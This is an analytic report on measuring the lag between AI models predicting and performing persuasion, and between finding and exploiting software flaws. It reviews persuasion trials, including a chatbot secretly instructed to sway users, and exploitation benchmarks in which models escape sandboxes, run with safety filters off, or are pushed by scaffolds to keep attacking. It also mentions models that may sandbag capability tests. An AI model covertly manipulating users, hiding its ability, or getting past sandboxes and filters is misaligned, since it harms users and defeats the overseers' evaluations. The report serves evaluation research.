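In persuasion, finding means predicting which argument will persuade a person, and acting means persuading that person in conversation. There is little evidence that AI models learn to find before they learn to act, although a good canvasser works out what a voter cares about before trying to change the voter's mind. By 2024, models were about as persuasive as ordinary people but still poor at predicting how individuals would react. They have since become more persuasive than expert debaters, apparently because they supply more facts.

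### Measuring predictions and changed minds

Researchers test whether a model knows what would persuade someone by showing it arguments that people have already reacted to, then asking which side won or what a particular reader thought afterwards. This is cheap because they don't have to recruit new people for each model.

To test acting, they run a randomised trial. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, assign each person at random to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, and then ask again. If higher numbers mean agreement with the model's side,

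effect = average final opinion after persuasion − average final opinion after a neutral conversation.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100. A trial can't show which, because no one can have both the persuasive conversation and the control conversation. It therefore can't identify the individuals the model persuaded or give a conversion rate. The lag L(θ) is also hard to apply, because correct predictions and shifts in opinion can't be measured by the same success rate. The best substitute is to compare when models first matched people at each task.

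### GPT-4 as judge and debater

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from a website whose users had voted on who argued better and recorded their own views before and after each debate. The models had to choose between "for", "against" and "tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
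|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side most voters found more convincing | 43% | 61% | 61% |
| Predict a voter's view before the debate | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Predict a voter's view after the debate | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The people in the first row are individual voters on the site, and those in the other two are paid crowdworkers.

GPT-4 matched people on all three tasks, but people did badly on the last two. Reading the debate hardly improved GPT-4's predictions of voters' views over those it made from their personal details alone. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that it could identify what would change someone's mind, because many voters presumably kept their original view. Noise in people's reactions caused some of the errors, but not all. A conventional statistical model trained on voters' details and their views on other issues correctly predicted at least 55% of their views from before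 the debate.

The same version of GPT-4 was also tested on persuading people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) recruited 820 people in the United States for short written debates against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 82% higher than with a human opponent. For example, if 30% of people moved after debating a person, about 44% would move after debating GPT-4. Without the details, the increase was 21%, which could easily be due to chance.

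GPT-4 did at least as well as ordinary people both at knowing what would persuade someone and at persuading them, so by that standard no lag was visible in that generation. An earlier model may have reached that level in one ability first, but the order depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 was far behind people at judging debates but level with them at predicting individual views. Salvi and colleagues review studies in which the older GPT-3 wrote messages about as persuasive as people's. These results leave open the possibility that persuading came first, although writing one message is easier than holding a debate.

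Anthropic's tests from the same year point in that direction. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) found no statistical difference in persuasiveness between arguments written by Claude 3 Opus and those written by people. The researchers also had models score how persuasive the arguments were. Those scores did not correlate well with people's judgments, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *can we predict persuasiveness better than anthropic*.

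### Persuading without reading the other person

A game called MindGames separates the two abilities more directly. The player must persuade a target by choosing which facts about some proposals to reveal. In one version the player is told what the target knows and wants, and in the other the player has to find out by asking. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when it was given this information and worse when it had to ask for it.

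A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), found the same weakness in o3, a later OpenAI model. But in two more realistic experiments, o3 persuaded at least as well as people did. Compared with human players, it gave its targets more information and appealed less to what they thought and wanted.

If o3 could persuade people without working out what was on their minds, finding may not work as an early warning, because a model that scores low on finding might still be able to act. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a benchmark for both abilities, starts instead from the idea that a model able to write persuasively should also be able to judge what persuades.

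### Size, training and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes models persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much each change added.

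| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A second model picks the best reply, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the best reply, for closed models | 0.6 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 |
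| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were less than eight months apart. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute, getting the same improvement from size alone would take roughly 160 times as much compute. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size would have missed this improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried several ways of using personal details, but these added much less than Salvi and colleagues' result would suggest.

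The "second model" rows come closest to measuring how finding contributes to acting. The team trained a copy of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This method applies the generation-verification gap to persuasion, with people's opinions as the score. The method helped closed models less, possibly because their replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

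With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, went from about 6 points to 9 and caught up with the older GPT-4o. Once somebody had built a good predictor, it made the persuading model better in the next conversation. This kind of training can therefore directly improve a model's ability to act, without a period when models can predict what will persuade but can't yet use the prediction.

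### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI models with groups of increasingly skilled people, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

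| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

During coaching, debaters could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they used about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. They knew what a more persuasive reply looked like but still couldn't match the AI, probably because they couldn't write as much as quickly. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached group.

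The models' lead therefore seems to come from the amount of information they deliver. If they had understood their listeners much better than the debaters did, some of the lead should have remained when length and speed were limited. Testing whether a model can predict individual reactions would have been a poor way to forecast when models would overtake experts.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI's effect was nearly three times as large, but the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. In a follow-up survey a few months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect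 on donations, and the changes in opinion had shrunk a great deal for both AI and human persuaders.

When models became more persuasive than people depends on the kind of persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference between models and people. Results varied widely between studies, which the paper suggests may reflect the subject and how interactive the exchange was. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

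### Eight weeks of hints

All these trials give the model a willing listener and a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without either. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

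The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hints moved it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a fuller measure of opinion, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the hints. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference, because both models behind the chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, shifted opinions substantially when they argued openly in a separate trial. But the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned.

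The scarcity of openings accounts for only part of the shortfall. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those conversations, the effect on the people reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So the effect fell by a factor of about two because the covert chatbot had few openings, and by a further factor of about five because a passing remark persuades less than an open conversation. In a conversation where basic income came up, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the covert chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

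A tester would conclude that these models had the ability to act if they used the open conversation, but barely had it if they used the covert test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong results in studies have not turned into persuasion in the real world.

### Is there a lag to use?

Forecasters can't currently use persuasion to estimate the lag between a model knowing what would persuade someone and being able to persuade them. GPT-4 matched ordinary people at both. Some models have beaten expert debaters, but none of these studies measured how well those models predict people's reactions. Few studies test both abilities in the same model, and none of these follows both through several generations of models.

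Better studies would still have to deal with random variation in people's reactions. Even with about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, the 2026 estimates of the AI's lead have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That is almost as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so a trial of this size could easily miss the difference between one model generation and the next.

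Persuading people in ordinary use lags behind persuading them in a paid study, but the delay depends on companies and users as well as on models, and it could end without a new model. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to users' daily news and some suggested questions to the home page, and the share rose to 60% within three weeks. A company that wanted a large effect would probably have to argue more openly, which users would notice. Even the covert version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could watch for such a change by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more political.

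## How much of the lag is only weak testing?

In the eight-week persuasion trial, an open conversation changed opinions far more than covert hints did, although the models behind both could argue well. Scores in security tests also depend on the set-up. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of, and it includes the tools, instructions, attempts and money that testers give the model. With weak elicitation, an ability seems to arrive later than it really did. If weak testing delays the recorded date of finding by d_f months and the recorded date of acting by d_a months,

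measured lag = true lag + d_a − d_f.

If weak testing delays the recorded dates for finding and acting equally, the measured lag between them is still correct. The lag is too long if weak testing delays the date for acting more. This is a serious risk because acting usually takes more turns, tools and money than finding. For example, each of Claude Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about 16 times as much as a crash.

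Suppose a model released in January needs 2 million tokens to find a flaw and 20 million to exploit it, and testers stop every run at 5 million. They record that it can find flaws but not exploit them. Its successor, released in August, needs 4 million tokens to exploit a flaw, so it succeeds within the limit. The testers report a lag of seven months, but the January model could already exploit the flaw if given more tokens.

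### Larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how scores rise as models use more tokens. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Mythos Preview, the newest of the five, at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, apparently because it could get no further.

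Newer models also used fewer tokens on the exercises they could solve. If the token budget is fixed, this saving can look like a new ability, as in the invented example.

A larger token budget doesn't always help. Nearly doubling the tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points on average, while a tenfold increase on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath raised them by about 12. Even a model that runs out of tokens may not do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet gained almost nothing from a much higher limit.

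More time made only a modest difference to GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. It exploited 120 flaws with two hours per task. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a public result of 129 with six hours per task, on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

Some evidence suggests that a large budget helps attacking more than analysis. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a test of investigating security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. Comparing different models doesn't show whether any one of them would have done better with more tokens, and investigating an incident is a different task from finding a flaw.

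### Coaching and scaffolds in ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley tested how much the set-up matters by running ExploitBench in three ways. In the standard set-up, every model used the same simple scaffold and received no help during a run. In the coached set-up, the scaffold messaged the model when the model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three-quarters of its turns, or stopped early. The third set-up was OpenAI's Codex CLI, which they used only for GPT-5.5.

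The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, with which each model reached each stage.

| Model and set-up | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Took full control | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
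| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Mythos Preview, standard | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 more with using flaws than with triggering them. The number it triggered rose by about a fifth, while the number it used to control memory, the third of the five tiers, rose by more than two-thirds. The share of triggered flaws that reached the third tier rose from 48% to 69%. Testing without coaching can therefore create a false lag by understating the model's ability to use flaws more than its ability to trigger them. However, coaching did not get GPT-5.5 past the sandbox more often.

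The same messages halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's results at both stages. Failed connections to the model may be part of the reason, since they ended about three times as many coached runs early as uncoached ones. With coaching, Mythos Preview used more flaws to escape the sandbox but slightly fewer to take full control. A set-up that gets the best results from one model may therefore be a poor test of another.

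The gap between models was far larger than the gap between set-ups. GPT-5.5 took full control through one flaw in Codex CLI and none in any other set-up, while Mythos Preview did so through at least 16 in both of its set-ups. Only Mythos Preview passes in any of these set-ups if the threshold is a third of the flaws, but if one flaw is enough, GPT-5.5 also passes in Codex CLI.

### Agents that stop too early

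Lee and Brumley took the weaker models' unused turns as a sign that a larger budget would not have helped them. But a model that stops with turns left may still be able to get further. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this on ExploitBench with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and allowed them up to 2,000 turns instead of 300.

They compared three ways of responding when the model stopped. In the first, the run ended. In the second, a standard message asked the model to continue, and when the model's record of the run became too long, it wrote a summary and restarted from that. In the third, the model also restarted when it began to stop repeatedly, and its summary had to list as unproven any claim that something was impossible.

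The results below are for the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited.

| Model | What happened when it stopped | Abilities shown, out of 16 | Runs that got beyond the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Run ended | 3.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Continued | 6.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Continued, with extra restarts | 6.7 | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Run ended | 4.1 | 3% |
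| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Continued | 6.4 | 19% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Continued, with extra restarts | 7.6 | 29% |

The longer budget did little by itself. When the models were allowed to stop early, they ended more than 90% of their runs before using all 2,000 turns. In the third set-up, MiMo took full control through five of the 21 flaws and DeepSeek through two, up from none for either model in the first.

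With a threshold of 20% of these flaws, MiMo fails in the first set-up, where its runs end when it stops, and passes in the third. Testers who used only the first set-up would have credited full control to a later model and overestimated the lag. Their error would probably be smaller for finding, because reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw make up only five of the 16 abilities, and the models already showed about four on average in the first set-up.

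Additional turns helped less as the runs went on. In the second set-up, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 abilities across all 41 flaws between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying to stop in 42% of its turns.

The models often misjudged what was possible. In 61 cases across the two models, a model achieved an ability after one of its summaries had declared it impossible. This casts doubt on Claude Opus 4.7's low score on ExploitGym, where it often gave up because it judged a flaw unexploitable. Wang and colleagues report that it used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each task, while the older Opus 4.6 used 67 minutes.

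Kang and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.7 or any other closed model, so their results don't show how far Opus 4.7 would have got. They calculate that MiMo, in the third set-up, showed 67% of the abilities on the 21 flaws in at least one of three runs, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5 in Lee and Brumley's coached runs. But MiMo had almost seven times as many turns. When testers get better at elicitation over time, comparing new results with old ones makes the models seem to improve faster than they did.

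Continuing was also cheap. The third set-up raised DeepSeek's average cost per run from $0.21 to $2.82, so cost is a poor reason to leave it out when testing models like these.

### Better scaffolds and specialised training

Researchers recognised early that a finished model could still improve a great deal. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed methods such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

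Wang, Guo and colleagues' scaffold, DoGNAVY-Exploit, shows that such gains can be large for open-weight models. It divides the job into stages and has several agents try different approaches at once. The agents share a record of what they learn and receive expert guidance for each stage.

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 exploited 79 flaws with this scaffold and 39 in a public test using Claude Code. The newer GLM-5.3 exploited 157 with the scaffold and 130 in the public test. The public tests covered 869 tasks, while Wang, Guo and colleagues ran only 225 and 485 of these, chosen by their own security experts. The totals are therefore more informative than the success rates, because running the remaining tasks could only have added to the scaffold's successes. However, the scaffold had eight hours per task instead of six, and its agents worked in parallel.

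Some of the improvement came from human expertise. On 40 tasks chosen to cover a range of difficulty, GLM-5.3 exploited 30 flaws with the full scaffold, 24 without the expert guidance and 18 when it could try only one approach at a time. An attacker without that expertise might get less out of the same model.

A weak scaffold can also limit finding more than it limits acting. In CVE-Bench, an agent attacks 40 serious flaws in web applications, with or without a description of each flaw. All the results below use GLM-5.2.

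| Scaffold | Success without a description | Success with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 85% |
| OpenCode, a general coding tool | 65% | 87.5% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit | 97.5% | 100% |

If the model exploited the flaws it found as often as the ones described to it, it found about 59% of all the flaws with the basic scaffold and 97.5% with the best one. Tests with the basic scaffold therefore missed much of the model's ability to find flaws but showed most of its ability to exploit known ones. In the formula, d_f would be larger than d_a, and the measured lag would be too short or negative.

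Training a model to act on the problems it finds can shorten the lag without improving its general ability. Suppose a model released in January finds half of the flaws in a set and exploits a fifth of the set. In April, its developer trains the same model on exploitation exercises, and it then exploits half of the set. The lag is three months, but without that training it might have lasted until the next model generation.

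Those three months are a real lag, unlike one caused by a small token budget, because the trained model did not exist before April. But a forecaster who followed only general ability would not have predicted the change. Similarly, in persuasion, a predictor trained on past conversations helped Llama 3.1 8B catch up with a much stronger model. It may also have happened in OpenAI's Linux runs, which produced nearly six times as many distinct exploits after the company switched to a specialised security model. That model was also newer, so general progress may explain much of the increase.

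### Refusals and safeguards

Companies often put filters around a model to block dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues ran most of their ExploitGym tests with these filters off, then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools. In the rest, the model explored the target but made no progress towards an exploit. With the filters on, a tester would have recorded a success rate of zero for a model that could exploit 13% of the flaws. Filters probably interfere less with requests to find and report flaws, because those look more like ordinary defensive work.

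A lag measured with filters on is relevant to people who use the public product as its maker intended. But it is little help in estimating when the model became capable of exploitation, or what attackers could do if they bypassed the filters.

Models can also refuse because of their training, even with the filters off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. It solved 54 (6%) and could have solved at most 90 (10%) without refusals. If it had solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, it would have gained only about two. Refusals therefore had little effect on its score, but testers can only estimate this effect if they count refusals separately from failed attempts.

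### Remembered flaws and suspected tests

When a model's training data includes test items, the effect on the measured lag depends on what the model memorized. Memorized reports that identify the faulty function, as with old smart-contract attacks, make the model look better at finding flaws, so the lag looks longer. Memorized explanations of how to exploit a flaw make it look better at acting, so the lag looks shorter.

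ExploitBench changes the memory layout between checks, which makes it harder to succeed with a copied exploit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none received credit. A model can still use techniques it remembers, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Wang and colleagues' results are also partly protected from memorisation, because complete exploits for many of the flaws they used are not widely available.

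A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already reliably tell tests from real use, and warns that some may deliberately do badly on capability tests (sandbagging). If a model did this only when asked to write exploits, the measured lag would be too long. If it hid its ability to find problems equally, both measured dates would be too late, but the lag between them could still be right.

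The size of this error is unknown. cheema argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 measures how often the model suspects a test, but gives almost no indication of how much this changes its behaviour or in which direction. A model can also notice a test without underperforming on it, so testers can't correct an exploitation score just by counting how often the model notices.

### A minimum standard for measuring the lag

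A credible estimate requires equal effort on finding and acting, which does not mean equal spending. If exploiting a flaw costs 16 times as much as triggering it, the same small budget may be generous for one and useless for the other. Testers should instead raise the budget for each ability until the score nearly stops improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures this with

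g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀(2),

where B is the largest budget tested. The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. The paper treats anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. A flat curve still shows only the limit of one set-up, as Kang and colleagues' results make clear.

*Beyond Success Rate* recommends using completed runs to work out what the score would have been with a lower budget, so testers don't need to repeat every run at every budget. This keeps the model and the attempt the same, although a model told about the lower budget might have worked differently.

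Tests of finding and acting should also give models the same feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when they weren't. If an exploitation test confirmed each success and the finding test gave no feedback, the comparison would favour acting.

Testers should try several scaffolds, including the developer's own tool and one that makes the model continue after it stops. They can use the best scaffold for each ability and confirm the result with new runs, since the best of several scores is partly luck. They should use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, or that are still not public. They should also turn filters off and report refusals separately.

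ExploitBench and ExploitGym each meet only part of this standard:

| Requirement | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort on both abilities | Same runs measure triggering and exploiting, but not unaided discovery | Measures exploiting only |
| Several scaffolds | Two for most models, three for GPT-5.5 | One for each model |
| Budget curves | One limit of 300 turns | Up to six hours, for two models |
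| Fresh flaws | Public flaws | Public flaws |
| Filters off | Eight models tested in their public versions | Yes, in the main tests |

If a test mainly underestimates a model's ability to act, the lag it measures is best treated as an upper limit. Defenders who planned around the full lag would probably have less time than they expected.

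## Can the date of the second ability be forecast from the first?

Adding a typical lag to the date when models began finding a new kind of problem does not yet give a reliable date for when they will be able to act on it, because the lags measured so far are too few and vary too much. Several other methods are meant to forecast the second ability more directly. Researchers have measured how accurate some of these are, but mostly on tasks other than exploitation.

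### The lags so far

| What models did first, then second | Threshold | Clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced Firefox flaws from patches, then exploited them | 40% of flaws | Public announcement | 0 to 4.5 months |
| The same | 10% of flaws | Public announcement | At least 2 months |
| Reproduced Windows flaws from patches, then exploited them | 40% of flaws | Public announcement | Still running in June 2026 |
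| Triggered browser-engine flaws, then exploited them (OpenAI's models) | Most triggered, many exploited | Model generation | About one, possibly more |
| Found Linux flaws, then exploited them (OpenAI's October run) | Any success | One run | None measurable |
| Found flaws in short code, then wrote the harder practice exploit | Half of all models | Survey date | At least about a year |
| Found smart-contract flaws, then exploited them | 60% | Public release | −2.5 months |
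| Passed single-skill security tests, then long scenarios | 50% | Public release | At least 2 months |
| Solved expert security tasks, then attacked a whole network | First success | Public announcement | About a year |
| The same | 60% | Model version | Possibly only the time between two versions of one model |
| Predicted what persuades people, then persuaded them | Level with ordinary people | Model generation | None visible |

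Reward hacking has no row because no study has followed recognition and use of the same loopholes across generations.

A lag of about three months would fit both Firefox results and the step from single skills to long scenarios. It would also fit OpenAI's browser-engine results, since GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July. This is weak evidence for a three-month lag because the bounds are so loose that many other lags would fit nearly as well. Three months is clearly wrong for smart contracts and for the first complete network attack. The lag depends as much on the threshold as on the kind of task, as the two rows for network attacks show.

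The lag between the two abilities seems to shrink over time, from about a year for network attacks to a few months for Firefox and then to nothing in OpenAI's Linux run. But these are different tasks, and the longest lags may be missing because they haven't ended yet. To show that the lag is shrinking, testers would need to measure it on similar targets of increasing difficulty, and nobody has published such measurements.

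Even if the lags all came from one stable process, three cases would say little about the next. The usual formula for a prediction interval, which assumes that the values follow a bell curve, is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of cases, s their standard deviation and t a multiplier that is large when n is small. Take 3 months for hardened software, 12 for network attacks and −2.5 for smart contracts. The mean is 4.2 months, s is 7.3 and t is 4.3, so the 95% interval runs from about −32 to 41 months.

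A simpler calculation does not assume that the lags follow a bell curve. If the next case comes from the same process as the n earlier ones, the chance that its lag falls between the shortest and longest so far is (n − 1) / (n + 1). With three earlier cases that is 50%, and a forecaster would need 19 to reach 90%. The error defenders should worry about most is a lag shorter than all the earlier ones, which has a chance of 1 / (n + 1), or 25% with three cases.

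The three cases may also amount to fewer than three independent ones. Claude Mythos Preview ended the lag both for Firefox, at the 40% threshold, and for AISI's simulated network, so both lags depend partly on when that one model arrived.

### A precursor in small models

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether one ability can be used to forecast when another will appear. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. The precursor was a component of the model that learns to look at the previous token.

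The precursor appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. Howe set a rule that the ability would follow 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor, then tested it on new runs. The rule was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The fixed gap failed when Howe changed how the models were learning. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (how much the model changes at each step, and how much text it learns from at once) made the gap about 2.3 times as long. A proportion held up better. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared 84% of the way to the ability, so

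time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of precursor.

Howe also looked for false alarms by training ten models that could never gain the ability, in a language where the precursor was useful for other reasons. The precursor appeared in all ten models. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign of the copying behaviour.

Both problems could easily arise with finding and exploiting flaws. Developers change their training methods between generations, which could change the lag. They also have reasons to improve finding by itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A model trained this way could pass a finding threshold early without being close to exploiting flaws, although the practice may improve both abilities.

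Some of the variation may be unavoidable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten versions of a model at each of several small sizes. The versions gained the same ability at different points in training, and at the smallest sizes some never gained it. Howe could measure such variation by training dozens of models, but a company trains very few frontier models.

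### Extrapolating from intermediate steps

Instead of waiting for a complete exploit, a tester can measure each step towards one. In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, the tester starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

If a model succeeds at each of four milestones 20% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.16%. Measuring that rate directly would take more than 600 attempts for each expected success.

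Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks, with 100 complete attempts at each. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task when an attempt counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order, and on seven tasks when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the method usually underestimated the success rate because agents reached the answer by routes the milestones didn't include.

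Exploitation has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 ran unauthorised code in 36 ExploitGym tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 15 of them. Milestones that counted only the intended flaw would have missed more than half of its successes.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks on which the agent fails at a milestone. At each step, a human expert picks the first useful option from the agent's list of suggestions, and the further down the list that option is, the more the estimated chance of success falls. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more. The estimate halves at every step even if the expert always picks the agent's first suggestion, when the agent needed no help.

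A record of failure at every step is also easy to misread, because its implications depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed ten times at each of a task's four milestones. It asks how many more attempts at single milestones the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

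When each milestone has the same small success rate p, the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is approximately

B × p^k if a failure erases all progress, and (B × p)^k / k! if it erases none.

A failed browser exploit may crash the browser and force the attacker to start again, but intruders in a company network may keep each machine they have taken. The same test results would therefore be much less reassuring for the network. In both cases, the calculation assumes that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the tester's starting points.

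These methods estimate what a current model can do. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to extrapolate across model generations, and a recent case shows that the result can be much too late. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 30 March 2026 that the best public models had gone in 18 months from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it. A straight line through those results would put the complete attack well over a year away, but Mythos Preview, announced eight days after the report, completed a similar attack.

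### Extrapolating from general capability

Another approach is to forecast the second ability from how good models are overall. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started with standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. They reduced the scores to three numbers per model, which kept about 97% of the variation between models. The numbers roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, each rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. An S-shaped curve then converts them into a score on a harder task:

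score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁ to S₃ are the three numbers and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. On two benchmarks for agents, they accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and other held-out models from models that scored more than 10 points lower. These predictions depended heavily on the models' programming ability. In May 2024, they also published predictions for four supposedly emergent abilities, and these held up on models released over the next four months.

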